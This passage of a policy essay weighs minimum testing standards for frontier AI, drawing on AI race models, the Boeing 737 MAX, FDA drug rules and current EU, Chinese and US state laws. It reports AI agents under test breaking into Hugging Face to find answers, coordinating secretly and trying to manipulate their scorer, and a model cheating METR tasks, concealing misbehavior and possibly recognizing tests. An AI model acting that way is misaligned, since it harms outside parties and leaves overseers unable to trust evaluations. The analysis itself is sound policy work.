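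The case against sanctions in the innovation zone omits harm to anyone but the racers. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. They report that their results for short races hold even when the racers share the damage from a disaster, but a biological weapon built with a badly tested model would mostly hurt people outside the race. Counting those people would shrink the innovation zone, perhaps to nothing. The argument against over-regulation is stronger for tests of ordinary product quality, where a failure mainly hurts the company that sold the product.

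The length of the race also matters. In a long race, the prize is far off, so developers care more about what they earn in each round, and safe strategies tend to win without regulation. When risks are low, the racers can even be too cautious for their collective good, and Han and colleagues would then encourage risk-taking. AI development resembles the short race if the first company to build a much more powerful system will take most of the profits, and the long race if developers expect to go on sharing a market for decades.

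More competitors make matters worse, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The dilemma zone grows because a larger group is more likely to include someone unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) found less need for regulation when a few players compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. An evenly connected grid of players brought almost no improvement. The few leading AI developers nearly all compete with one another, so the original model, in which everyone competes with everyone, is probably closer to their situation.

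#### Punishments, rewards and pledges

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which a safe developer can punish an unsafe one by slowing it down, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate. It can also reward another safe developer by speeding it up, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions reduce its own speed.

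In the dilemma zone, punishment usually reduced unsafe behavior at least as much as rewards did. Strong punishment worked even when the punisher lost as much speed as its target. Rewards did better only when they took a lot from the giver but helped the recipient even more. They also encouraged free-riding, because a safe developer did better by accepting rewards without giving any. But in the innovation zone, punishment that was effective and took little from the punisher suppressed risk-taking that would have left the racers better off, while rewards did not.

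Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how risky a technology is. Where the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products, they think strong sanctions may work better. These conclusions apply only loosely to a testing floor, because a regulator is not in the race and does not slow itself down by fining a company.

The best objection to sanctioning all unsafe behavior is that the risk is hard to know in advance, but this objection is weaker against a duty to test. A company that runs a dangerous-capability evaluation learns something about how risky its AI system is, which the developers in these race models never do. Under a two-stage scheme like Anthropic's, the result would determine which systems need longer and more expensive tests.

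*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tries to avoid the problem in another way. Developers choose whether to pledge to act safely, and only those who break a pledge are sanctioned. In the main version, developers who are willing to pledge act safely only if their rival also pledges, so a rival that refuses can't count on a slow opponent. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), Han reports that these pledges significantly reduced unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone without affecting the innovation zone.

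Pledges don't require the regulator to estimate the risk, but developers decide whether to make them, and they weigh only the losses they would bear themselves. A developer whose model mainly endangered other people could refuse to pledge without penalty, whereas a legal floor on testing would still apply to it.

#### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this race. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

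The researchers found no difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, although they had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. In the most detailed analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after the rival had made one. Players also seemed to take more risks when they were behind, though that result was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

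If companies behave the same way, larger private losses would deter them less than the worked example implies, and assurance about their rivals would matter more. That would favor a floor over liability alone. But the researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, and the players were individuals, not companies with lawyers and boards. The experiment also didn't include a floor, so it can't show directly whether one would have made people play more safely.

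### Minimum standards in other markets

Economists studied minimum quality standards long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland considered markets, such as medicine, in which buyers can't tell good sellers from bad ones. Good sellers then can't charge more for their quality, so some leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard can help by keeping out the worst sellers, though it hurts buyers who would have accepted lower quality for a lower price. Leland also showed that a profession that sets its own standard may set it too high, because with fewer competitors, its members can charge more.

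AI customers have the same difficulty, since they can't see how long a company tested its model. Leland's warning about professions supports Anthropic's worry that industry-led groups may favor costly rules. But the members of these groups would also have a reason to keep the tests themselves easy, because outsiders would bear much of the harm from a bad model. A group could therefore adopt a standard that requires expensive documentation but is easy to meet.

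Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) models two companies whose customers can see quality. The companies choose different quality levels to avoid competing as hard on price. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality company to improve. The higher-quality company then improves too, to stay distinct, but by less, so the gap narrows and the two compete harder on price. A well-chosen standard therefore benefits customers and lowers the higher-quality company's profits.

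In both Ronnen's model and the extended race model, a floor can make the more careful company more careful still. That company gains in the race model because the floor restrains its rival, but it loses in Ronnen's because its quality stands out less. The race model seems the better guide for catastrophic risks, since Ronnen's mechanism depends on customers who will pay for quality, and few will pay extra to protect strangers.

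#### Which company should have to meet the floor

A floor can also backfire if it covers the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a general-purpose developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for medical use. Each can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. In the simplest version, revenue rises with the safety of the final product.

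Suppose the developer and the specialist share the revenue equally and have the same costs. Under Laufer and colleagues' formulas, the developer brings the model to a safety level of 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If the government then requires the specialist alone to reach 0.49, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the specialist has to make up the difference. The specialist does only what the law requires, so the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The developer's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25, and the specialist's falls from about 0.19 to almost nothing.

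A floor of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product doubles safety from its unregulated level and raises each company's payoff to 0.25. Without a rule, neither company could trust the other to spend that much, so the floor makes their commitments credible. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

These two companies are partners in a supply chain, not rivals, and they earn more from a safer product. Both features make a floor look more attractive to companies than it may be in a race. But the warning about weak floors on specialists does not depend on whether the companies are rivals. It is a reason to put testing duties on companies that train frontier models as well as on those that adapt them.

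### What the models assume

Most of these calculations assume that a company can't secretly ignore the floor. In the race model, a runner-up that could drop below a floor of 0.3 unnoticed would be a threat to the leader again. Even the suspicion of cheating would give the leader a reason to cut its own safety from 0.5 back to 0.4. A floor therefore has to give rivals some evidence that everyone is complying.

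The calculations also assume that tests lower risk. If the required tests were useless, the two companies in the worked example would each pay 5 for them and still face the expected loss of 10. They would earn 35 each, less than the 40 they earned by skipping the tests. Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by defining safety as the probability that nothing goes wrong, but a legislature can only require particular tests or results, which may not make a disaster less likely.

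Finally, the rule has to cover every competitor. The floor of 0.3 helped the leader only because it restrained the runner-up, so it would not help if the runner-up were in a country without a floor.

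## What must a testing floor specify to have any effect?

A law that only required developers to test their models for safety would let each of them decide what to test, how long to spend and what to do about a bad result. A testing floor has to specify at least some of these things to remove the competitive disadvantage of being cautious.

### Which models and which risks

Most proposals cover only the most capable models, because few small companies build anything that could help make a biological weapon. They usually set the threshold by computing power, revenue or spending. The European Union, for instance, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, as Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note in *Catastrophic Liability*.

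A regulator can check a threshold on training computing power fairly easily, but a company can design a model to stay just below it. If the runner-up in a race does this, it can skip the tests, and the leader is under the same pressure as before.

A threshold based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid. But somebody has to test the model to find out whether the rule covers it, so a company that never tests can claim not to know. To prevent this, regulators could require a cheap screening test from a much wider group of companies. Or they could fine any company whose untested model turns out to have a listed capability, which would give companies near the threshold a reason to test.

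The floor also has to specify which risks companies must test for. If each company chose its own, the one that left out the expensive tests would gain time. The required list should start with harms to people who are not customers, such as an attack on a power grid, because companies already have a commercial reason to test for faults that would drive customers away.

A testing floor that lists only dangerous abilities would leave out how a model tends to behave. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and focused on its abilities, which METR considers the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR also noted that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior, based on METR's own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared. A floor limited to abilities would not require anyone to look for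 this behavior.

### When the tests must happen

A floor could require tests before a developer trains a model further, uses it inside the company, or releases it. Release is the easiest point to police because everyone can see it, but it comes too late for some risks. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* points out that a model its developer has judged too dangerous to release could still get out by accident.

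A rule that applies only at release also lets companies keep racing by using models internally before testing is complete. Kierans and colleagues warn that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their own research. Suppose Company A tests a model for two months before its researchers may use it, while Company B uses its model from the first day while testing it. Both can release on the same date, but B has had two extra months of help with its next model. The more AI contributes to AI research, the further this delay puts A behind.

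Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer, which would remove B's advantage. The wait would do more for safety if developers also had to complete specified tests during that time.

Tests during training would catch problems earliest, but stopping a training run leaves very expensive hardware idle. A floor could limit that cost by requiring short automated tests at set intervals and a pause only if one of them indicated a problem. The Centre for Future Generations wants governments to go further by defining which systems are too risky to build at all and requiring safety guarantees before development begins. This would reduce reliance on late tests, but a regulator couldn't test an unbuilt model and would have to judge it from the developer's plans and from earlier models.

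#### When a test causes the harm

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test at OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and they looked for secret information that would help them cheat. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

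The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR was one of three outside researchers who spent six days at OpenAI investigating. She said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers, and turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them and might catch them cheating.

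The researchers had so much material that they relied on AI agents to analyze it, including one that had taken part in the attack. Cotra told Axios they did not believe it had deceived them, but they had no way to confirm this. They also focused on a single week in July, although OpenAI had seen agents break out of test environments as early as May.

A floor that applied only to releases would not have covered this attack, because it happened during a test. A badly designed floor could even make such attacks more common. If the law required more evaluations of dangerous capabilities but set no standard for running them, a company could save time and money by containing them badly, which would put its more careful rivals at a disadvantage.

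A floor should therefore set minimum standards for isolating and monitoring the agents under test. It should also require testers to stop the test when agents leave their assigned task, and to tell any outsider who may have been harmed. Cotra calls better security alone a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. She wants developers, researchers and governments to create uniformly enforced minimum standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. Removing that motivation would address the cause, but it depends on research that nobody has finished, and rules on containment and reporting could come sooner.

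### How much access and how much time

An evaluator who can only query the public version of a model learns relatively little about it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final model and a "railfree" version. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, and OpenAI answered questions about its safety practices.

METR thinks even more access will be necessary. It found the model's misbehavior partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a future model misbehaved much less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to evade monitoring. METR says traditional testing before deployment can't distinguish the two, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

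Investigating an incident requires even more access. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. That would be excessive for a routine release, but if each developer decides how much to show, the most open one gives evaluators the most to criticize, while a secretive rival gets a cleaner report. A common minimum for access removes that disadvantage for open developers.

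A floor can require either a list of tests or a number of days of testing, and the choice affects the race. Suppose the law requires a list of tests that Company A completes in 30 days and Company B in 10. B launches 20 days earlier. That head start is fair if B automated its tests well, but B could also get it by testing carelessly. If the law instead requires both companies to wait 30 days, B gains nothing by hurrying, but it could test for one day and do nothing for the other 29.

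Requiring both the list and the wait would avoid the worst problems of each, but it would delay some harmless models. The two-stage testing that Anthropic has proposed could reduce these delays, because only models flagged by the fast automated test would have to go through the full waiting period.

### Who tests and who pays

A company that tests its own model has a reason to go easy on it. Hiring an outside evaluator helps, but if the developer chooses and pays the evaluator, strict evaluators may lose business to lenient ones, creating a race to the bottom among evaluators too. A regulator could prevent this by assigning evaluators and paying them from a fee charged to all developers.

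The evaluator also has to be free to report unfavorable findings. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says the review did not change its conclusions and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR cautions against treating its evaluation as robust formal oversight. A law could solve much of this problem by letting evaluators report to a regulator without the developer's permission.

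#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airliners have long had to be certified by a regulator before they can carry passengers. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

New flight-control software called MCAS played a critical part in both crashes. It could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, and it relied on a single sensor. Both times, the sensor gave false readings and the software repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

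The FAA had delegated some of its certification work to Boeing employees. Delegation has a practical advantage because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best. The Department of Transportation's inspector general acknowledges that the FAA has historically had an excellent safety record, but found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the employees doing the FAA's work were adequately independent. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

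Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure among the five main factors the committee identified, along with faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts.

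The inspector general shared the House report's concern about independence. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which took place after the crashes, when Boeing was trying to get the MAX back into service. This corroboration matters because Democratic staff wrote the House report, and a skeptic might suspect a bias toward regulation.

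Airbus needed certification too, so both manufacturers were competing above a floor. The floor did not remove the pressure on Boeing to save time and money, and because Boeing did so much of the certification work, that pressure could affect the certification itself. An AI regulator would be at greater risk of this than the FAA, since it would probably know less about the models than the FAA knows about aircraft and would have to delegate more.

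Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX had complied with the rules, and the inspector general agreed that they had followed the established process. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed, because an aircraft that complied with it had crashed twice. An AI model could likewise pass every required test and still be dangerous, if the tests didn't cover the ways it could cause harm.

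### What result blocks a release

A numerical pass mark works only if the test can still measure the model, though it seems to treat all competitors alike and leave little to dispute. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a test can fail to measure a model.

METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon," the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model cheats, such as by exploiting a bug in the test. But METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup, so the time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

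Suppose a law blocked the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. This limit is hypothetical, but the time-horizon estimates come from METR.

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 40-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Block |
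| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Block |

The model is the same in every row, and there is an argument for each rule. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it may have shown a different and more worrying skill. Discarding the runs in which it cheated avoids having to decide how to score them, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

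METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. An expert can reasonably combine evidence this way, but a developer could challenge the result more easily than a clear failure on a fixed test. Some of the evidence also came from the company being evaluated.

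A testing floor needs a rule for inconclusive results. If a developer may release a model whenever the tests are inconclusive, it gains by using tests that can't measure the model properly, and a rival that pays for better tests is more likely to find a reason to stop. If an inconclusive result blocks release, developers have a strong incentive to improve the tests, but the rule will delay some harmless models while they do. In the meantime, a regulator could allow release to a small number of vetted customers if that restriction would contain the risk being tested.

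Models can sometimes recognize that they are being tested and may behave better as a result, so even a clear pass is weaker evidence than it looks. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of new models are dangerous, that a test catches 90 percent of those, and that safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognize the test and hide what they can do, the test catches only 45 percent of them, and that chance rises to about 6 percent. A regulator should therefore look at a model's behavior in real use as well as its test results.

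### What happens after an update

Developers keep changing their models after release, which can invalidate earlier test results. The Centre for Future Generations cites research in which further training removed a model's safety mechanisms for as little as $200. It also reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI found that adding tools and other supporting software can give a model dangerous new abilities, including deception and cyberattack.

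If a floor exempts updates, a developer can avoid it by calling its next model an update. The 737 MAX, the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, received an amended certificate instead of a new one. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not adequately deal with new technology in existing aircraft, and still lists its recommendation to revise the rule for changed products as open.

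Requiring every test again after every change would be the opposite mistake. A developer might then put off fixing a security flaw to avoid weeks of testing. A better rule would require the quick screening test after each significant change. It would require the full set if the screening results changed noticeably, or if the developer added powerful tools, opened the model to many more users or relaxed its safeguards.

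Approval should apply only to the version that evaluators tested, with the same safeguards switched on, because competition encourages developers to relax safeguards. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The Centre for Future Generations says engineers had disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car seem overcautious next to competitors' vehicles. An AI developer could similarly pass its tests with strict safeguards and then loosen them when customers complained that the model refused too many requests.

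### The price of a high floor

US drug regulation gives some idea of the burden a demanding floor can impose. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided within 180 days that the company had not adequately shown it to be safe. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. It also removed the 180-day limit and gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people.

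Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new chemical compounds reaching the market fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how much of the fall was due to the new law, he used data for 1948–62 to build a statistical model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole decline to the law.

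Peltzman concluded that most of the missing drugs would have been useful. If exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as doctors gained experience with them, but it barely did. He valued the lost benefits at $300 million to $400 million a year, added $50 million for weaker price competition, and subtracted less than $75 million for savings on ineffective drugs. The net effect on patients was like a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion they spent on drugs each year.

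The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors lighter regulation, notes that new drugs for high blood pressure kept appearing in Britain from 1963 to 1973, while the FDA approved none.

Peltzman's estimate was controversial. Two years later the same journal published a comment on it by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975), and an essay from the Cato Institute describes the policy community's reception of such studies as "exceedingly chilly." The statistical model rests on only 15 years of data. Other causes could also have contributed, such as a shortage of scientific ideas or greater caution after thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe.

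A worldwide shortage of ideas should have affected both Britain and the United States, but the United States went from introducing 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 to only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. This change supports Peltzman, though it doesn't prove that the law caused the entire decline.

Peltzman's evidence that the law failed to screen out bad drugs is less convincing. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70. The share fell by about half, though the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Peltzman answered that people had spent so little on ineffective drugs before 1962 that eliminating all of that waste would not have made up for the loss.

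Peltzman's estimate is hard to apply to AI mainly because it leaves out drug safety, which he treated separately. Before 1962, companies already had to show that their drugs were safe, and the FDA had used that rule to keep thalidomide off the US market. The requirement added in 1962 was proof that drugs worked. A testing floor for biological weapons or cyberattacks is closer to the older safety rule, whose costs Peltzman did not measure.

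Peltzman's argument also depends on customers learning from experience. Doctors stopped prescribing many of the drugs that didn't work, so the market corrected some mistakes without the FDA. Nobody can rely on that process when a single mistake could kill thousands of people who never used the product. His findings are therefore a good reason not to make AI developers prove that their models are useful, but a weaker reason not to require tests for catastrophic risks.

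Testing requirements can also do harm by causing delay. Peltzman acknowledged that his method was inadequate for unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, and a safety rule can delay both kinds. An AI model that speeds up medical research could be far more valuable than an average new drug, so delaying it could do far more harm.

A deadline for the regulator would limit the delay. A 180-day limit suits drugs but would be too slow for AI, because it is longer than the lead most AI developers have. If a missed deadline meant automatic approval, a developer could exploit a very short limit by handing over its evidence late and letting the time run out. The clock should therefore start only when the regulator has everything it needs.

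### Does the minimum become the most anyone does?

Opponents of minimum standards argue that companies will treat the minimum as a target. A developer that used to test for six months may cut back to three once the law requires only three, and its managers will be able to answer complaints by pointing out that they meet the legal standard.

Models of competition differ on whether firms do more than a floor requires. In the race model, a floor made the leader more careful even though the leader was already above the minimum. But in the supply-chain model of Laufer and his coauthors, the specialist did only what the law required.

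Experience in the nuclear industry supports the objection. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found critical safety problems had persisted in Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster despite formal compliance. The system had encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge."

Kierans and colleagues think liability can give companies a reason to do more than the minimum. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can be stricter than common practice. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was normal at the time. The court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could meet every legal testing requirement and still be liable for skipping a cheap additional test.

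Whether this changes a company's behavior depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. In the earlier example of a market worth 100, suppose an extra month of testing costs a company 7 in wages and lost sales and reduces the chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The disaster would cause damage of 1,000. If the company had to pay for all of it, the extra month would reduce its expected liability by 10, leaving it 3 ahead. If the company could pay no more than 300 before going bankrupt, its expected liability would fall by only 3, leaving it 4 behind.

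A legal cap on damages, like bankruptcy, limits how much a company can lose. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering a similar cap to AI companies that get certified, as a reward for adopting rigorous safety practices. That could persuade companies to get certified, but the cap would then weaken their reason to do more than certification requires.

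Audits can reward extra testing sooner than lawsuits, which come only after someone has been harmed. If auditors grade how thoroughly a company tests, insurers and customers can favor more careful companies. A report that says only "pass" gives no credit for testing beyond the minimum. Kierans and colleagues cite research showing that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators on how well they manage risk overall, not just on whether they meet the minimum. Auditors can give such a grade without revealing what an unreleased model can do.

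A legislature could also undermine these incentives by accident. Companies that accept a testing floor may ask in return for a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from lawsuits if they meet the floor. If the protection were complete, extra testing would bring no legal benefit, and companies would be much more likely to do only the minimum. A narrower rule could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care but still let a court decide that a company should have done more.

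## What testing do laws and official agreements now require?

The European Union, China and three American states have passed rules that affect how developers test AI models, and the US federal government has set up voluntary reviews. Few of these rules set a minimum standard. China has a numerical pass mark, but it covers illegal or offensive content, not help with weapons. The European Union requires tests for catastrophic risks but has no pass mark. The state laws require developers to publish and follow their own plans for managing risk.

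| Rule | Must developers test? | Who chooses the tests? | Is there a pass mark? | Can the government block a release? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most capable models | The developer, using state-of-the-art methods | No | Not in advance, but it can demand withdrawal | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | As its own published plan provides | The developer | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
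| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | An outside auditor, if the developer hires one | No | No | None for developers |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As its own published plan provides | The developer | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | As its own published plan provides, with a yearly outside audit | The developer | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
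| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for public services that can shape opinion | The developer, from a national list of risks | Yes, 90% | Yes | Orders to correct or suspend the service |
| US order of June 2026 | No | Federal agencies | None made public | No | None |
| US export controls of June 2026 | No | Nobody | None made public | Yes, by barring foreign users | Penalties under export law |
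| White House Accord | No | The company and its auditor | No | No | None |

### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

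The Act requires developers to test using standardized methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). But it does not list specific tests, set a minimum length for testing, or define a result that automatically stops a release. Developers may also do all the testing themselves.

The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they will comply. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to release only models that meet them. They also promise to use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to an existing one that counts as safe or they can't find suitable experts.

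Both exceptions are reasonable, because repeating tests on a nearly identical model wastes time and qualified evaluators are scarce. But a developer in a hurry has a reason to interpret the exceptions broadly. It can stress how little a new model differs from the last one, much as Boeing certified the 737 MAX as a version of an older aircraft. It also has little reason to search hard for an evaluator if failing to find one saves several weeks.

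According to CSIS, the industry complained that the Code's requirement for outside evaluators went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, insists that companies should not "grade their own homework." The Act accepts internal evaluation, so the industry has a point about the law, and Bengio's argument is better understood as a criticism of the Act itself.

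Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine the developer. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it for refusing. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a badly tested one could be on sale for months before the Commission had built a case.

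#### Which models and incidents the Act covers

The Act covers more models than the American state laws because its threshold of 10^25 calculations is a tenth of theirs. As of May 2026, according to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI was tracking around fifteen models between the two thresholds and only three above both. These counts are probably too low, since companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, but they suggest that the choice of threshold greatly affects who has to comply. The EU's AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to the rules, so a developer can't be sure of avoiding them by staying just under it.

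The EU also covers more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. That protects the public against more dangers, but it gives developers more to test for. Without a minimum amount of testing for each risk, a developer could test thoroughly for manipulation and only briefly for biological weapons.

Incident reports could show regulators which tests failed to catch a problem. Under the Code, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But the duty to report depends on how the law defines a serious incident. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the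 AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI attributes this at least partly to legal uncertainty, which would be easier to fix than deliberate concealment. Either way, the regulator may not learn that a model has behaved in ways its tests didn't predict.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

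These developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must address. One is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could cause a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Other subjects include the use of outside evaluators and the risks from using a model inside the company.

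By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The law does not require outsiders to be involved, and it does not forbid releasing a model that did badly. However, a developer breaks the law if it releases such a model after promising in its framework to hold it back.

SB 53 is stronger than a simple disclosure rule because California's attorney general can now sue a developer that ignores its own safety policy for up to $1 million per violation. Before 2026, such a developer faced mainly embarrassment.

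But a developer can change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification. Suppose Company B's framework promises three months of testing and Company A is about to launch. B can change the promise to one month, release its model and publish its reasons afterward. The public would learn that B had cut its testing, which is more than anyone could reliably learn about OpenAI's shorter tests in 2025, but A would still have lost its head start.

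The law may also discourage specific promises. A developer that commits to 60 days of testing breaks the law if it stops after 50, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" testing, so a cautious lawyer would recommend vague wording. In Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and her colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. If the state accepts vague frameworks, the duty to follow them will require very little of developers.

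Disclosure can still put pressure on companies that test the least. According to CSIS, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Comparing companies should become easier now that large developers have to publish their assessments. But developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and two companies can describe very different amounts of work in similar words.

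SB 53 deals with internal deployment better than a rule that applies only at release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so rivals can't use them to judge how close they are to the leader. But the developer can propose a different "reasonable schedule" and still decides which assessments to do.

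#### What New York removed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, in a weaker form than the one Bores defended in 2025. The final version no longer bans the release of models that a company's own tests show to be too dangerous, and it uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both states allow only 24 hours when someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

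New York's legislators also dropped a requirement to use outside evaluators, after fierce opposition. According to CSIS, California had added the same requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut down a dangerous model completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

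CSIS concludes that modest laws pass when they mirror what the industry already does, while demanding ones fail. The laws that pass are therefore less useful as a remedy for a race. The most careful developers already publish safety frameworks, so requiring them to do so changes little. The requirement affects less careful rivals more, but they can meet it without testing as much as the careful developers do.

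#### Illinois's audits

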